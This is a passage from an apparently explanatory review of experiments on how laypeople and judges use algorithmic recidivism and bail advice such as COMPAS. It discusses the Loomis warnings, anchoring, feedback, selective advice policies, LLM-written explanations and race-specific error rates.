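Barenstein found that the mistake hardly changes the accuracy of COMPAS or its false positive and false negative rates. It matters more for the 2019 experiment, because the machine there was much better at recognising people who would not reoffend than people who would. If only 36.2% of the defendants reoffended, and the machine's and participants' error rates stayed the same, the machine's accuracy would rise from 68% to about 72%. Participants' accuracy would be about 60.5% without advice and 62.5% with it, a gain of two points instead of 1.4. Predicting "no reoffending" for every defendant would be right 64% of the time, more often than participants with the machine's help.

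## Do warnings about the machine's limits help people use its advice?

Participants in the 2019 experiment moved towards wrong advice about as readily as towards right advice. A court could attach a written warning to a risk score to encourage judges to use it more carefully. Wisconsin's highest court has required such warnings at sentencing since 2016. Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested those warnings on people with jury experience. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the likelihood of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions.

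### The case of Eric Loomis

The warnings come from the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors in La Crosse accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

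The judge also received a presentence report, which describes an offender's background, with COMPAS scores attached. The scores placed Loomis at high risk of pretrial, general and violent recidivism. The report included a warning that courts should not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge nevertheless mentioned the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under earlier supervision, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

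Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process. He could not check whether the score was accurate, because the company kept its method secret. He also objected that the score described a group instead of him as an individual, and that the tool took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all these arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, even if he could not see how the software weighted them. The judge also had other information about him, so the sentence did not rest on group statistics alone. The court accepted that using sex made the tool more accurate and found no proof that the judge had taken Loomis's sex into account.

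The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Judges may use them to help assess whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but the scores must not determine the answer. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge had done so and had later explained that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. In *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, equivant, the company behind COMPAS, presents the ruling as permission for Wisconsin to keep using the tool within these limits.

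### The five warnings

The court ordered that any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must warn the judge of five things:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
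- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin's population.
- The developers intended COMPAS for corrections officials' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not design it for sentencing.

The court expected this information to help judges assess how accurate a score is and how much weight to give it. Researchers can test whether it does. The law professor Danielle Citron doubted at the time that it would. In *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), a post by the privacy organisation EPIC, she warns that people tend to rely on automated decisions "even when they suspect system malfunction".

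None of the five warnings includes an error rate. The warning about group data applies to almost any forecast of behaviour. A judge who thinks that young men with several convictions often reoffend is also using group data, although the groups come from the judge's experience.

Only the warning about minority offenders specifies a type of defendant and a direction of error. A reader needs to know the defendant's race to use it, and the 2019 vignettes left that out. Even knowing the defendant's race, the reader would not know how large a correction to make. The warning about the missing Wisconsin study gives no direction of error, since the tool might overestimate or underestimate risk there.

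### Moving the warnings from sentencing to bail

*Loomis* concerned the sentencing of a man who had pleaded guilty, whereas a bail judge deals with someone who has not yet been convicted. A forecast of reoffending is only part of a sentencing decision, because the judge also considers punishment and the seriousness of the crime. The forecast matters more at a bail hearing, so a warning about it has a good chance of affecting decisions in an experiment on bail.

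Some of the ruling does not apply well to bail. The warning that COMPAS's developers did not intend it for sentencing has little relevance, since COMPAS includes a scale for pretrial release. The ban on using a score to decide whether to imprison someone would remove much of the purpose of a pretrial tool.

The court also addressed its warnings to judges, who would see the same text in report after report. They might learn to skip it, or they might become more cautious as they saw more cases. An experiment in which laypeople judge fifty cases cannot show which would happen over years of use.

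### What Engel and Grgić-Hlača varied

*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* reports an experiment in which 878 laypeople from the United States with jury experience judged fifty past cases. The researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants estimated the likelihood of recidivism, stated their confidence and decided whether to grant bail. In the basic design, they first decided without seeing the machine's prediction.

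The researchers then changed the warnings, the cases and the procedure to see whether the result held.

| Variation | Result |
|---|---|
| The court's warnings | Likelihood estimates and confidence changed, but bail decisions did not |
| The same content in plain language | Essentially the same |
| Added information that the machine's accuracy is low | Essentially the same |
| The court's warnings, with no decision before the advice | Bail decisions did not change |
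| More defendants who committed violent crimes, with predictions of general crime | No change in results |
| More defendants who committed violent crimes, with predictions of violent crime | No change in results |
| Feedback on outcomes and payment for being right | A small, weakly significant effect |
| Feedback, payment and strong graphic warnings | People followed the advice less, especially when it was closer to the truth |

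Participants given the warnings did not get better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Most of the variations test a possible reason for this. Replacing the legal language, which could have hidden the message, with plain language made no real difference. Telling participants that the machine's accuracy was low did not help either, although the court's text lacked an accuracy figure and readers might not have known how seriously to take the warning.

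The court's warnings also did not affect whether people granted bail when Engel and Grgić-Hlača had some participants decide only after seeing the advice. So having already committed to an answer does not seem to explain why the warnings had no effect. This makes the result more relevant to courts, where a judge may read the score before forming a view.

Participants might also have paid little attention because the cases seemed minor, but including more defendants who went on to commit violent crimes did not change the results. The results were also the same whether the machine predicted general or violent crime, even though a tool that forecasts any new crime may be a poor guide to violence.

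The results changed only when participants learned the outcomes and earned money for being right. Even then, the effect was small and weakly significant (usually meaning a *p*-value between .05 and .10). It became significant at conventional levels when the researchers added strong graphic warnings. People can therefore respond to a warning if it is prominent enough and they have a reason to care. But this group also received feedback and payment, so the result does not show that graphic warnings would work alone.

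One significant result among many comparisons warrants some caution. If researchers ran eight independent tests and no variation had a real effect, there would be a 34% chance of at least one result with *p* < .05. However, the effect appeared under the strongest treatment, and a smaller one had appeared under feedback and payment. This pattern fits a real response better than an isolated result would. A replication with new cases would be more convincing.

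The finding that people got no better at identifying reoffenders also doesn't rule out a small benefit. Suppose the researchers split the 878 participants evenly between a group without warnings and the eight variations, with just under 100 people in each. If individual accuracy had a standard deviation of eight percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in final accuracy between two groups would extend about 2.2 points either side of the estimate. An experiment with groups of this size could rule out a large benefit from a warning but could easily miss a benefit of 1.4 points, which is how much the advice itself raised accuracy in the 2019 experiment.

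### How an estimate can change while the decision stays the same

The warnings affected people's estimates but not their decisions. Bail is a yes-or-no choice in this experiment, so a new estimate changes a person's decision only if it crosses the level of risk at which they would refuse bail.

The machine from the 2019 experiment can illustrate this. It predicted reoffending for 50% of the defendants who reoffended and about 15% of those who did not, so this prediction was 3.25 times as likely for a reoffender as for a non-reoffender. A person can combine that ratio with their own view of the case:

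odds after the advice = odds before the advice × 3.25

Suppose someone thinks that a defendant has a 40% chance of reoffending, which is odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67. After a prediction of reoffending, the odds become 2.17, a chance of 68%. If a warning makes the person trust the machine less and treat the ratio as 2, the odds become 1.33, a chance of 57%. The warning has lowered the estimate by 11 percentage points, but a person who refuses bail above 50% would refuse it either way. (The calculation assumes that the machine's prediction adds new information. People and the machine often use the same facts, so the real effect of the advice should be smaller.)

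The advice itself had a similar effect in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, where it changed participants' probability estimates more than their yes-or-no answers. A change in estimated risk might have more practical effect for judges than for these participants, because a judge can choose among several conditions of release and might choose a milder one after lowering the estimate from 68% to 57%. An experiment that records only whether people grant bail would not detect that difference.

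### Why a general warning cannot show which prediction is wrong

This calculation also shows why the warnings did not improve accuracy. A general warning is the same for every defendant, so it can make a reader trust all of the machine's predictions less, but it gives no reason to trust one prediction less than another.

If a person starts at 30%, a prediction of reoffending raises the estimate to 58% with a ratio of 3.25, but only to 46% with a ratio of 2. Here the warning does change the decision, from refusing bail to granting it, for every defendant whom the person would put at 30% and for whom the machine predicts reoffending. If 3.25 is the correct ratio, 58 out of 100 such defendants will reoffend, so disregarding the machine would make this person's forecasts wrong more often.

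A general warning can still improve accuracy if people trust the machine too much. If participants in this example had treated the ratio as 10, a warning that brought them down to 3.25 would have improved their estimates. But the 2019 participants relied on the machine too little to get the most from it, and warnings that made such people more sceptical would not correct that. When the advice contradicted their first answer, it was right 64% of the time, yet on balance they moved towards it in only about 20% of those cases.

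The effect on accuracy depends on how often people move towards right and wrong advice that contradicts them:

gain in accuracy = (*r* × *R* − *w* × *W*) / *N*

In the 2019 experiment, people made 5,150 judgements. They disagreed with the advice about 930 times when it was right and about 528 times when it was wrong. They moved towards the advice in 19% of the disagreements where it was right and 21% of those where it was wrong, and accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points. A warning that halved both shares would have cut the gain to 0.7 points.

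A warning can do more harm if it lowers *r* further than *w*. If *r* fell to 10% and *w* only to 18%, the gain would disappear, even though people would accept less wrong advice than before. These two shares are invented, but Engel and Grgić-Hlača found an effect in the same direction with feedback, payment and graphic warnings. Participants followed the advice less, and the reduction was greater when the advice was closer to the truth.

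The experiment shows a harmful pattern, but the reason for it is uncertain. People may have rejected good advice without recognising that it was good. If the machine is right in most of the cases where it contradicts people, then people who follow it less in general will mostly reject correct advice. People may also distrust a prediction most when it surprises them, and some surprising predictions would have corrected a mistake.

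### Information about the individual case

Information can help people tell good predictions from bad ones only if it varies between cases. In the 2019 experiment, the researchers showed participants an accuracy of 68% with every prediction. If they had instead shown 75% with predictions of reoffending and 65% with predictions of no reoffending, participants would have had a reason to accept the first kind more readily.

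A more detailed warning would not always change the best answer. Nine of the 12 reoffenders whom the machine missed had no earlier convictions or juvenile charges, so a court might warn readers that the machine often misses reoffenders with no record. But suppose the machine predicts that a group of people with no record will not reoffend, and 40% of them do. The prediction is still right for the other 60%, so someone who rejected it every time would make more mistakes than someone who always accepted it. The warning would help only if readers could use other information, such as the charge, to identify the riskier people in the group.

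Explanations of how a tool reached its result also vary between cases, but they serve a different purpose. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), eight sitting state judges thought aloud while considering cases with advice from the PSA. The researchers added counterfactual explanations, which describe how the tool's result would change if one fact about the defendant were different. One might be that the defendant would have scored lower with one fewer missed court date.

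At first, the judges mistook these hypothetical changes for real facts about the defendant. When the researchers gave more instructions in a second round, judges understood the explanations sooner, but their decisions still did not change. They considered it their job to decide about the actual defendant and ignored facts that did not apply.

That response was reasonable. An explanation of this kind shows which facts produced the score, but the prediction can be wrong even when the explanation is correct. If a defendant missed a hearing because of a hospital stay, the explanation could show the judge how much the absence raised the score, but the judge would have to learn about the hospital stay from another source.

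The judges worked in places that already used the PSA, which may have made them less open to a new way of presenting it. The study had eight judges and no comparison group, so it cannot measure how much explanations affect accuracy either. Its interviews are more useful for understanding how judges say they use advice. Several said they defer to the tool's recommendation in some circumstances. Even judges who described themselves as focused on the details of the case said they look at the scores before making a final decision and often defer to them.

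One judge in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* reported being asked to defer to the PSA. The researchers think the judge may have misunderstood, but a judge who believes this would have a strong reason to disregard a general warning. The 2019 participants were under no such pressure unless they were paid to agree with the machine.

Courts could also withhold advice in cases where it seems unlikely to help, rather than show it with a warning and leave the reader to decide whether to use it.

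### Reasons to warn judges anyway

A warning could be worth giving even if it never corrects a wrong prediction, because defendants have an interest in knowing what a court relied on and what is wrong with it. A court that presented a COMPAS score without mentioning that its method is secret, or that nobody had validated it locally, would leave out facts that a defence lawyer could use.

The duty to give reasons also has benefits that accuracy on fifty past cases does not measure. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Abrahamson agreed with the majority but wrote separately that a judge who considers COMPAS must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. The judge should address the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses. An appeal court can then examine how the judge used the score, and a defendant can dispute the reasoning.

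These arguments support disclosure more strongly than they support the Wisconsin Supreme Court's confidence that disclosure makes the scores safe to use. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS partly because it expected the warnings to help them give the scores the right weight. If judges respond as the lay participants did, they will read the warnings, perhaps feel less certain, and make the same decisions they would have made without them. The experiment did not test judges, so it cannot show that they would respond this way, but it does not support the court's expectation.

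Abrahamson also wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS works and had received few answers. The court could hardly have written more specific warnings without knowing this. It did leave defendants one way to challenge an individual score, by checking the information that went into it. If a clerk has entered someone else's conviction, the defence can show the judge that specific error.

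## Why do other lay experiments report different effects?

In the 2019 experiment on people with jury experience, machine advice raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Results from other lay experiments on similar cases range from a clear improvement to a small decline, and the experiments also differ in design. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of the field, names recidivism prediction as the most common task but notes that researchers define it in different ways. Some ask whether a defendant will reoffend, and others ask how likely that is.

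Four other studies, all with workers recruited on Mechanical Turk, are useful for comparison. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) tested several ways of presenting the same pretrial prediction. Vaccaro and Waldo (2019) tested whether COMPAS scores improve people's predictions, and then whether altering the scores changes those predictions. Fogliato and colleagues varied when people received the advice, and Noti and Chen varied which cases included advice.

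| Experiment | Participants | Answer | Payment for accuracy | When advice appeared | Without advice | With advice | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, main study | 103 | Yes or no | None | After a first answer | 60.2% | 61.6% | 68% |
| Vaccaro and Waldo, first experiment | 225 | Yes or no, and a risk score | $2 if right more than 65% of the time | With the case | 54.2% | 51.0% | 65.0% |
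| Fogliato and colleagues | 531 | Yes or no, and a probability | Up to $5 | With the case, or after a first answer | 57.5% | 57.5% | 66.3% |
| Green and Chen | 1,156 | Probability | Up to $2 | With the case, or after a first answer | 0.750 | 0.774 or 0.782 | 0.803 |
| Noti and Chen | 1,096 | Probability | Same procedure as Green and Chen | After a first answer | 0.719 | 0.770 | 0.80 |

The percentages are accuracy. The decimals are one minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

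The three experiments with yes-or-no answers found little or no gain, while the two that scored probabilities found clear gains. The three yes-or-no results are all compatible with a true gain of one point. Vaccaro and Waldo reported a drop of 3.2 points, but its *p*-value of .146 implies a 95% range from a loss of about 7.5 points to a gain of about 1.

### Why a probability scale shows larger gains

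Advice can move people's probability estimates a long way while changing few of their yes-or-no answers. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, participants who answered before seeing the tool's estimate then moved their own estimates 37% of the way to it, on average, but seldom changed a yes-or-no answer to match it. In Noti and Chen's experiment, which recorded only probabilities, people who received advice on every case moved about as far (32%).

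Experiments that record only yes-or-no predictions can miss improvements in participants' probability estimates. Suppose a participant estimates that a defendant has an 80% chance of reoffending, the tool says 40%, and the participant moves 37% of the way, to about 65%. The yes-or-no answer is still "yes", so its accuracy does not change. But if the true risk is 40%, the expected Brier score improves from 0.40 to 0.30.

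Brier scores can improve without people getting better at judging which defendants are riskier. Noti and Chen reused Green and Chen's sample of 300 defendants, 32.3% of whom missed court or were rearrested before trial. Someone who answered 30% for every defendant would have scored 0.781, about the same as Green and Chen's best group. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.75, which equals the average for Green and Chen's participants without advice and is higher than the average for Noti and Chen's. Advice could therefore have raised scores considerably just by making people's answers less extreme.

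Noti and Chen's error rates suggest that advice led participants to rate fewer defendants as high risk and also helped them distinguish defendants who broke their release terms from those who did not. Noti and Chen counted any prediction above 30% as high risk. Participants without advice rated 64% of the defendants who broke their release terms as high risk, along with 53% of those who did not, a gap of 11 points. With advice on every case, the shares were 58% and 38%, a gap of 20 points.

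Fogliato and colleagues found no such improvement. Accuracy, error rates and AUC were about the same with and without advice. The comparison was not randomised, because everyone judged 14 cases without advice before judging the cases with it. With advice, participants predicted a rearrest for 58% of defendants, about twice as many as the tool did. When Fogliato and colleagues lowered the tool's cut-off until it predicted as many rearrests as the participants, its reported error rates imply an accuracy of about 63%. So of the nine points by which participants were less accurate than the tool at its original cut-off, about four came from predicting too many rearrests and five from ranking defendants less well. Predicting "no rearrest" for everyone would have been right 58% of the time, slightly more often than participants with advice.

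Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the effect of advice in lab studies as modest. That description fits the yes-or-no results better than the probability results, where participants closed about half the gap between their own score and the tool's.

### Changing how the prediction appears

Green and Chen built their tool from five facts about each defendant: age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and any previous failure to appear. Its AUC was 0.66. Each participant read 40 short profiles, which also gave race and gender, and estimated the chance that the defendant would be rearrested before trial or miss court. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of six conditions:

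- no advice;
- the tool's percentage, shown with the profile;
- the same percentage, already filled in as the participant's answer;
- a first answer without advice, then the percentage and a chance to revise;
- the percentage, with a list of the facts that had raised or lowered it;
- the percentage, with the true outcome shown after each answer.

They measured each condition's gain as a share of the distance between people without advice and the tool:

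gain = (score in the condition − score without advice) / (tool's score − score without advice)

Showing the percentage with the profile gave a gain of 0.46, and asking participants for an answer before showing the percentage gave 0.60. Filling in the answer or adding an explanation did not differ significantly from showing the percentage alone. Showing outcomes as feedback reduced the gain to 0.01, so those participants did no better than people with no advice. Green and Chen also tested the six conditions on predicting whether borrowers would repay a loan. The conditions ranked similarly there, although feedback did not remove the whole benefit.

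The failure of feedback in Green and Chen's experiment seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' results, where feedback raised accuracy on violent arrests from 60% to 83%. The scoring may explain much of the conflict. In Green and Chen's experiment, 43% of answers to the first case matched the tool's percentage exactly. After participants had seen one outcome, that share dropped to an average of 26%, and they answered 0% nearly twice as often. Many participants apparently began to answer as if their predictions should be yes or no, like the outcomes they saw.

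For a defendant with a 30% risk, answers of 0% and 30% both count as "no" and are right 70% of the time. But the expected Brier score is 0.30 for an answer of 0% and 0.21 for an answer of 30%. Feedback that pushes people from 30% to 0% therefore worsens the Brier score without changing accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' low-base-rate cases, feedback moved many answers from "yes" to "no", which greatly improved accuracy.

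In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, feedback helped people judge their own performance. Their estimates of their own accuracy correlated with their real accuracy at 0.49 while they were seeing outcomes, and at −0.05 afterwards. Feedback did not make them more accurate, at least over 14 cases. They were right 57.7% of the time on the first seven and 57.3% on the next seven.

The evidence that answering first helps is weaker than the evidence that feedback hurts. The scores were 0.782 and 0.774, and the *p*-value was .041 in an experiment with several such comparisons. Fogliato and colleagues found almost identical accuracy whether or not people answered first, but a yes-or-no measure could easily miss a difference this small, so the two results do not really conflict.

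In Green and Chen's answer-first group, most of the gain also came before participants saw the advice on a given case. Their first answers scored 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw advice. Seeing the advice on the case added another 0.010. Green and Chen conclude that seeing the tool's earlier predictions had trained people to make better ones. Comparing only first and final answers would have missed most of the gain.

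None of the ways of presenting the prediction helped people recognise when to trust it. Participants' confidence was unrelated to how well they did on the pretrial task. In three of the five conditions with advice, the tool influenced people less on the predictions where it scored better, and in the other two there was no significant relationship. This is a demanding test, because the tool's score on a case depends partly on luck. For example, a 20% risk estimate can be the best available forecast for a defendant who is then rearrested. Still, the result is consistent with the 2019 jury-experience study, where people moved towards right and wrong advice about equally.

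### Do scores act as anchors?

In their first experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo showed 40 Florida defendants to three groups of 75 people. One group saw only the profiles, another also saw the COMPAS scores, and a third saw the scores with the warning about minority offenders from *Loomis*. Accuracy was 54.2% without scores, 51.0% with scores and 53.5% with scores and the warning. Neither the scores nor the warning made a significant difference.

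In their second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo lowered each defendant's COMPAS score by three points for one group of participants and raised it by three for another, keeping the scores between 0 and 10. The participants' own risk scores averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second (*p* < .0001). The researchers call this anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number one has just seen.

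They report that the first group's answers were 42.3% lower than the second group's, but they divided the difference by the midpoint of the two averages. Relative to the second group's average, the first group's answers were 35% lower. They also report an average anchoring index of 57%, meaning that the difference in people's answers was 57% of the difference in the scores they saw. The group averages suggest a smaller effect. People's answers differed by 2.1 points, which is 35% to 42% of the five- or six-point difference between the altered scores for defendants with original scores from 2 to 8.

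The two experiments are compatible, because the first measured accuracy and the second measured reliance. The second experiment had no group with unaltered scores, so it cannot show whether low scores lowered people's estimates more than high scores raised them.

Whether the second result shows a bias is also debatable. A COMPAS score contains information about risk, unlike the rigged dice in a well-known anchoring experiment, in which judges gave longer sentences after rolling a high number. Participants did not know that the researchers had altered the score, so it was reasonable for them to move towards it. They did, however, fail to notice or fully correct for an error of three points, which is a concern if a real tool contains such errors.

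Fogliato and colleagues tested anchoring in a different sense, by varying when people saw the tool's real estimate. People who saw it immediately gave final answers further from it than those who answered first, the opposite of what anchoring would predict. One explanation they offer is that people wanted to show they were doing the work themselves, and those who had already given their own answer could accept the tool's estimate more comfortably. This result does not contradict Vaccaro and Waldo's, since the size of a score can influence people strongly even if its timing does not.

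### Choosing when to give advice

Noti and Chen asked whether people would do better if they saw advice only on some cases. Participants first estimated a defendant's risk without help. The next step depended on their randomly assigned group.

| Group | When advice appeared | Right choice to show or withhold | Final score | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | Never | 52.5% | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
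| Random | On about a third of cases, by chance | 58.4% | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| Always | After every first answer | 42.0% | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| Learned policy | When a model expected it to help | 74.1% | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Omniscient | Only when it was closer to the outcome than the person's answer | 100% | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

The third column gives the share of cases in which the system made the right choice. Showing advice was right if the algorithm's estimate was closer to the outcome than the person's first answer, and withholding it was right otherwise. Always showing advice was right in only 42% of cases, because in the other 58% the person's first answer was at least as close.

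For the learned policy, Noti and Chen trained a second model to determine when to show the algorithm's advice. They trained it on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made about 500 defendants in an earlier experiment. For each prediction, the model received the defendant's description, the algorithm's estimate and the person's prediction, and it learned to recognise cases where the algorithm would be closer to the outcome than the person. In the new experiment, it showed advice on 37% of cases.

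People with the learned policy scored significantly higher (0.781) than people who saw advice every time (0.770). The benefit came from choosing the right cases, not just from showing less advice, because the random group also saw advice on about a third of cases and scored only 0.755. The policy withheld advice where the algorithm would probably have misled people, and participants in other experiments were poor at judging this for themselves.

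The policy lowered the false positive rate from 38% to 23% but raised the false negative rate from 42% to 51%. The sum of the two rates fell by about six points, so the policy did more than exchange one kind of mistake for the other. Still, a court that cares mainly about missed reoffenders might not want it. At the 30% cut-off, the new rates imply an accuracy of about 68%, the same as predicting that nobody would break their release terms.

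Noti and Chen also report that people with the learned policy outperformed the algorithm, 0.622 to about 0.60, on a linear score (one minus the absolute difference between the prediction and the outcome). But this score rewards exaggerated predictions. Answering 0% for every defendant would have scored about 0.68, higher than any group in the experiment, including the omniscient one. On the Brier-based score, which does not reward exaggeration, the algorithm was still ahead, 0.80 to 0.781.

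No court could use the omniscient policy, because it requires knowing what the defendant will do. Suppose a participant estimates a 40% risk and the algorithm estimates 20%. The algorithm's estimate is closer to the outcome only if the defendant complies, so the policy shows it only for a defendant who will comply. Likewise, the policy shows an estimate higher than the participant's only for a defendant who will break the terms of release. A participant who worked out this rule could always be right when advice appeared, by answering 0% if the advice was lower than their own estimate and 100% if it was higher.

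Noti and Chen included this group to find out how much a better policy could achieve. Its score of 0.825 is the highest that better timing could produce, given how these participants responded to advice. The learned policy achieved about a fifth of that possible improvement over constant advice. A real policy is unlikely to get close to 0.825, because much of what determines whether a defendant is rearrested is unknown at the hearing.

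A learned policy would also need judges to record an estimate of each defendant's risk before seeing any advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for another way to avoid relying on people to spot the machine's mistakes, which is to collect human and machine judgements independently and then combine them. It reuses 1,983 of Fogliato and colleagues' cases, among other data. Combining the judgements could improve accuracy, but it would take part of the final decision away from the judge.

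### Differences that design does not explain

Noti and Chen repeated Green and Chen's answer-first condition with the same 300 defendants and the same algorithm, but people without advice scored 0.750 in the earlier experiment and 0.719 in the later one. That gap is larger than the one Green and Chen found between people who got no advice and people who saw the percentage with the profile. Participants in the later experiment judged 50 defendants instead of 40, but that change seems too small to explain the gap. The workers may have differed in skill or effort.

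However, advice closed almost the same share of the gap between participants' accuracy and the algorithm's in both experiments (60% in Green and Chen's and about 61% in Noti and Chen's). The absolute improvement was larger in Noti and Chen's (0.051 compared with 0.032) because its participants started further behind the algorithm. This is one reason to compare experiments by the share of the gap closed as well as by points of accuracy.

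Vaccaro and Waldo's participants were right only 54% of the time without advice, while Dressel and Farid's were right 62% of the time on cases from the same Florida records. The lack of feedback explains little of this gap, since Lin and colleagues' participants also reached 62% without it. Vaccaro and Waldo used only 40 defendants, so their cases could have been several percentage points harder by chance. Careless answers may also have contributed to the gap. When Fogliato and colleagues inserted checks that told participants which answer to give, about 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey failed one and had to leave. Even those who passed spent a median of 10 seconds on each case.

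Careless participants could make advice look weaker by ignoring it, or stronger by copying it to save effort. Fogliato and colleagues found that dropping the fastest answers did not change their main conclusions, so haste does not explain why advice failed to improve their participants' ranking of defendants. Noti and Chen's participants did rank defendants better with advice. The experiments differ in their cases, outcomes, base rates and early feedback, and nobody has varied these one at a time to find out which matters.

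In some newer experiments, the advice and the participant's answer also take different forms. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), non-experts read a recommendation to grant or deny parole and then predict whether the person will commit another crime within two years. They have to work out what the parole recommendation implies about reoffending. A participant could agree that someone should get parole and still think a new offence more likely than not.

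### Advice written by a language model

The machine advice in the experiments above was a number, a label or a one-line prediction. A language model could instead write a paragraph about the defendant, with reasons. Two recent experiments used language models on recidivism cases, but only to explain predictions made by conventional statistical models.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, recruited people on Prolific to predict either reoffending from Florida records or a person's income. Everyone saw a statistical model's prediction, which was right for 62% of defendants. One group got no other help. The other two also read short comments by GPT-4 on how each fact in the profile might support the prediction, with one group seeing the comments one at a time and the other seeing them all at once. Neither format significantly improved accuracy compared with the prediction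 alone.

One possible reason is that the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain how the facts supported whatever the statistical model had predicted, so it argued for wrong predictions as well as right ones. Readers therefore could not tell whether a prediction was right from the fact that it came with a plausible argument.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used data on how earlier participants had reacted to each comment to show only those most likely to lead to a correct decision, instead of showing them all. This raised accuracy and reduced reliance on wrong predictions. As in Noti and Chen's experiment, people did better when a system trained on human responses chose what to show them.

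In *More Isn't Always Better*, 348 people predicted reoffending, income and whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet again, with advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right in 35 of 50 cases, and GPT-4o wrote a short explanation from the three facts that mattered most to the model's prediction. Across the tasks, people were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. People tended to follow the advisers too readily when they all agreed, and a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform.

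Some of the benefit of three advisers may have come from better advice rather than from how people used it. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right 78% of the time. These advisers learned from the same records, so they probably shared many mistakes and the true figure would be lower. Shared mistakes also make agreement less informative than it looks, because all three can be wrong for the same reason.

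These experiments give some reason to expect that people will have trouble telling right advice from wrong when it comes from a language model, as they do with numerical scores, and that fluent explanations will not solve the problem. They provide little evidence about how strongly people would follow a language model's own prediction. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also several generations old, and newer models may write more persuasively. More persuasive text would increase reliance, but it would improve accuracy only if the advice were right in most of the cases where it changed people's minds.

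A language model could also read a full case file and point out a fact the judge had missed, which the tools in these experiments could not do. Testing this would require long files, whereas participants in both experiments saw a short profile containing everything the machine was given.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments on a different task, in which people were asked six questions, with or without the option of consulting a language model, and could decline to answer any of them. Access to the advice made people less willing to decline, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money for being right. Recidivism experiments usually require an answer to every case, so they would not detect such an effect. A judge who is unsure about a defendant can sometimes ask for more information before deciding, but could be less likely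 to do so if advice removes the doubt.

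## Does advice change who is misjudged and how much risk counts?

Every mistake counts equally toward accuracy, so accuracy can stay the same or rise even when advice shifts mistakes from one group of defendants to another. Suppose people judge 100 defendants from group A and 100 from group B, first without advice and then with it. In each group, 40 defendants reoffend.

| | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy |
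|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, without advice | 20 | 16 | 64% |
| Group A, with advice | 26 | 8 | 66% |
| Group B, without advice | 20 | 16 | 64% |
| Group B, with advice | 10 | 24 | 66% |
| Both groups, without advice | 40 | 32 | 64% |
| Both groups, with advice | 36 | 32 | 66% |

Accuracy rises by two points in each group. Across both groups, false positives fall and false negatives stay the same. But the false positive rate rises from 33% to 43% in group A and falls from 33% to 17% in group B. If a court jailed everyone whom people expected to reoffend, it would jail six more people from group A who would not have reoffended, and ten fewer such people from group B.

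People's mistakes can differ by the defendant's race even without advice. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) recalculated Dressel and Farid's results separately for Black and white defendants. Participants were right about 62% of the Black defendants and 63% of the white ones, but the false positive rate was 47% for Black defendants and 31% for white defendants. The false negative rate was 31% for Black defendants and 43% for white defendants. A repeat of the experiment with new participants and the same defendants produced a similar pattern. The vignettes in both experiments left out race, so participants must have been responding to other facts that differ between the groups, probably including criminal history.

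### The same tool, with Black and white defendants

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested whether people respond to a tool differently for Black and white defendants. They trained the tool on US Department of Justice records of defendants released before trial, then selected 500 defendants whose records they had not used for training. Of these, 29.8% missed court or were rearrested.

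In June 2018, 601 workers on Mechanical Turk completed the task, and Green and Chen kept the 554 who passed their checks. They had randomly assigned 250 of them to judge without advice and 304 to see the tool's risk percentage with each profile. Each participant estimated the risk for 25 defendants in steps of 10 percentage points. The profiles gave the five facts that the tool used, plus race and gender, which it did not use. Participants earned $2 and a bonus of up to $2 based on the Brier score of their estimates.

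| | Without advice | With advice | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the Brier score | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate, with a cut-off of 50% | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

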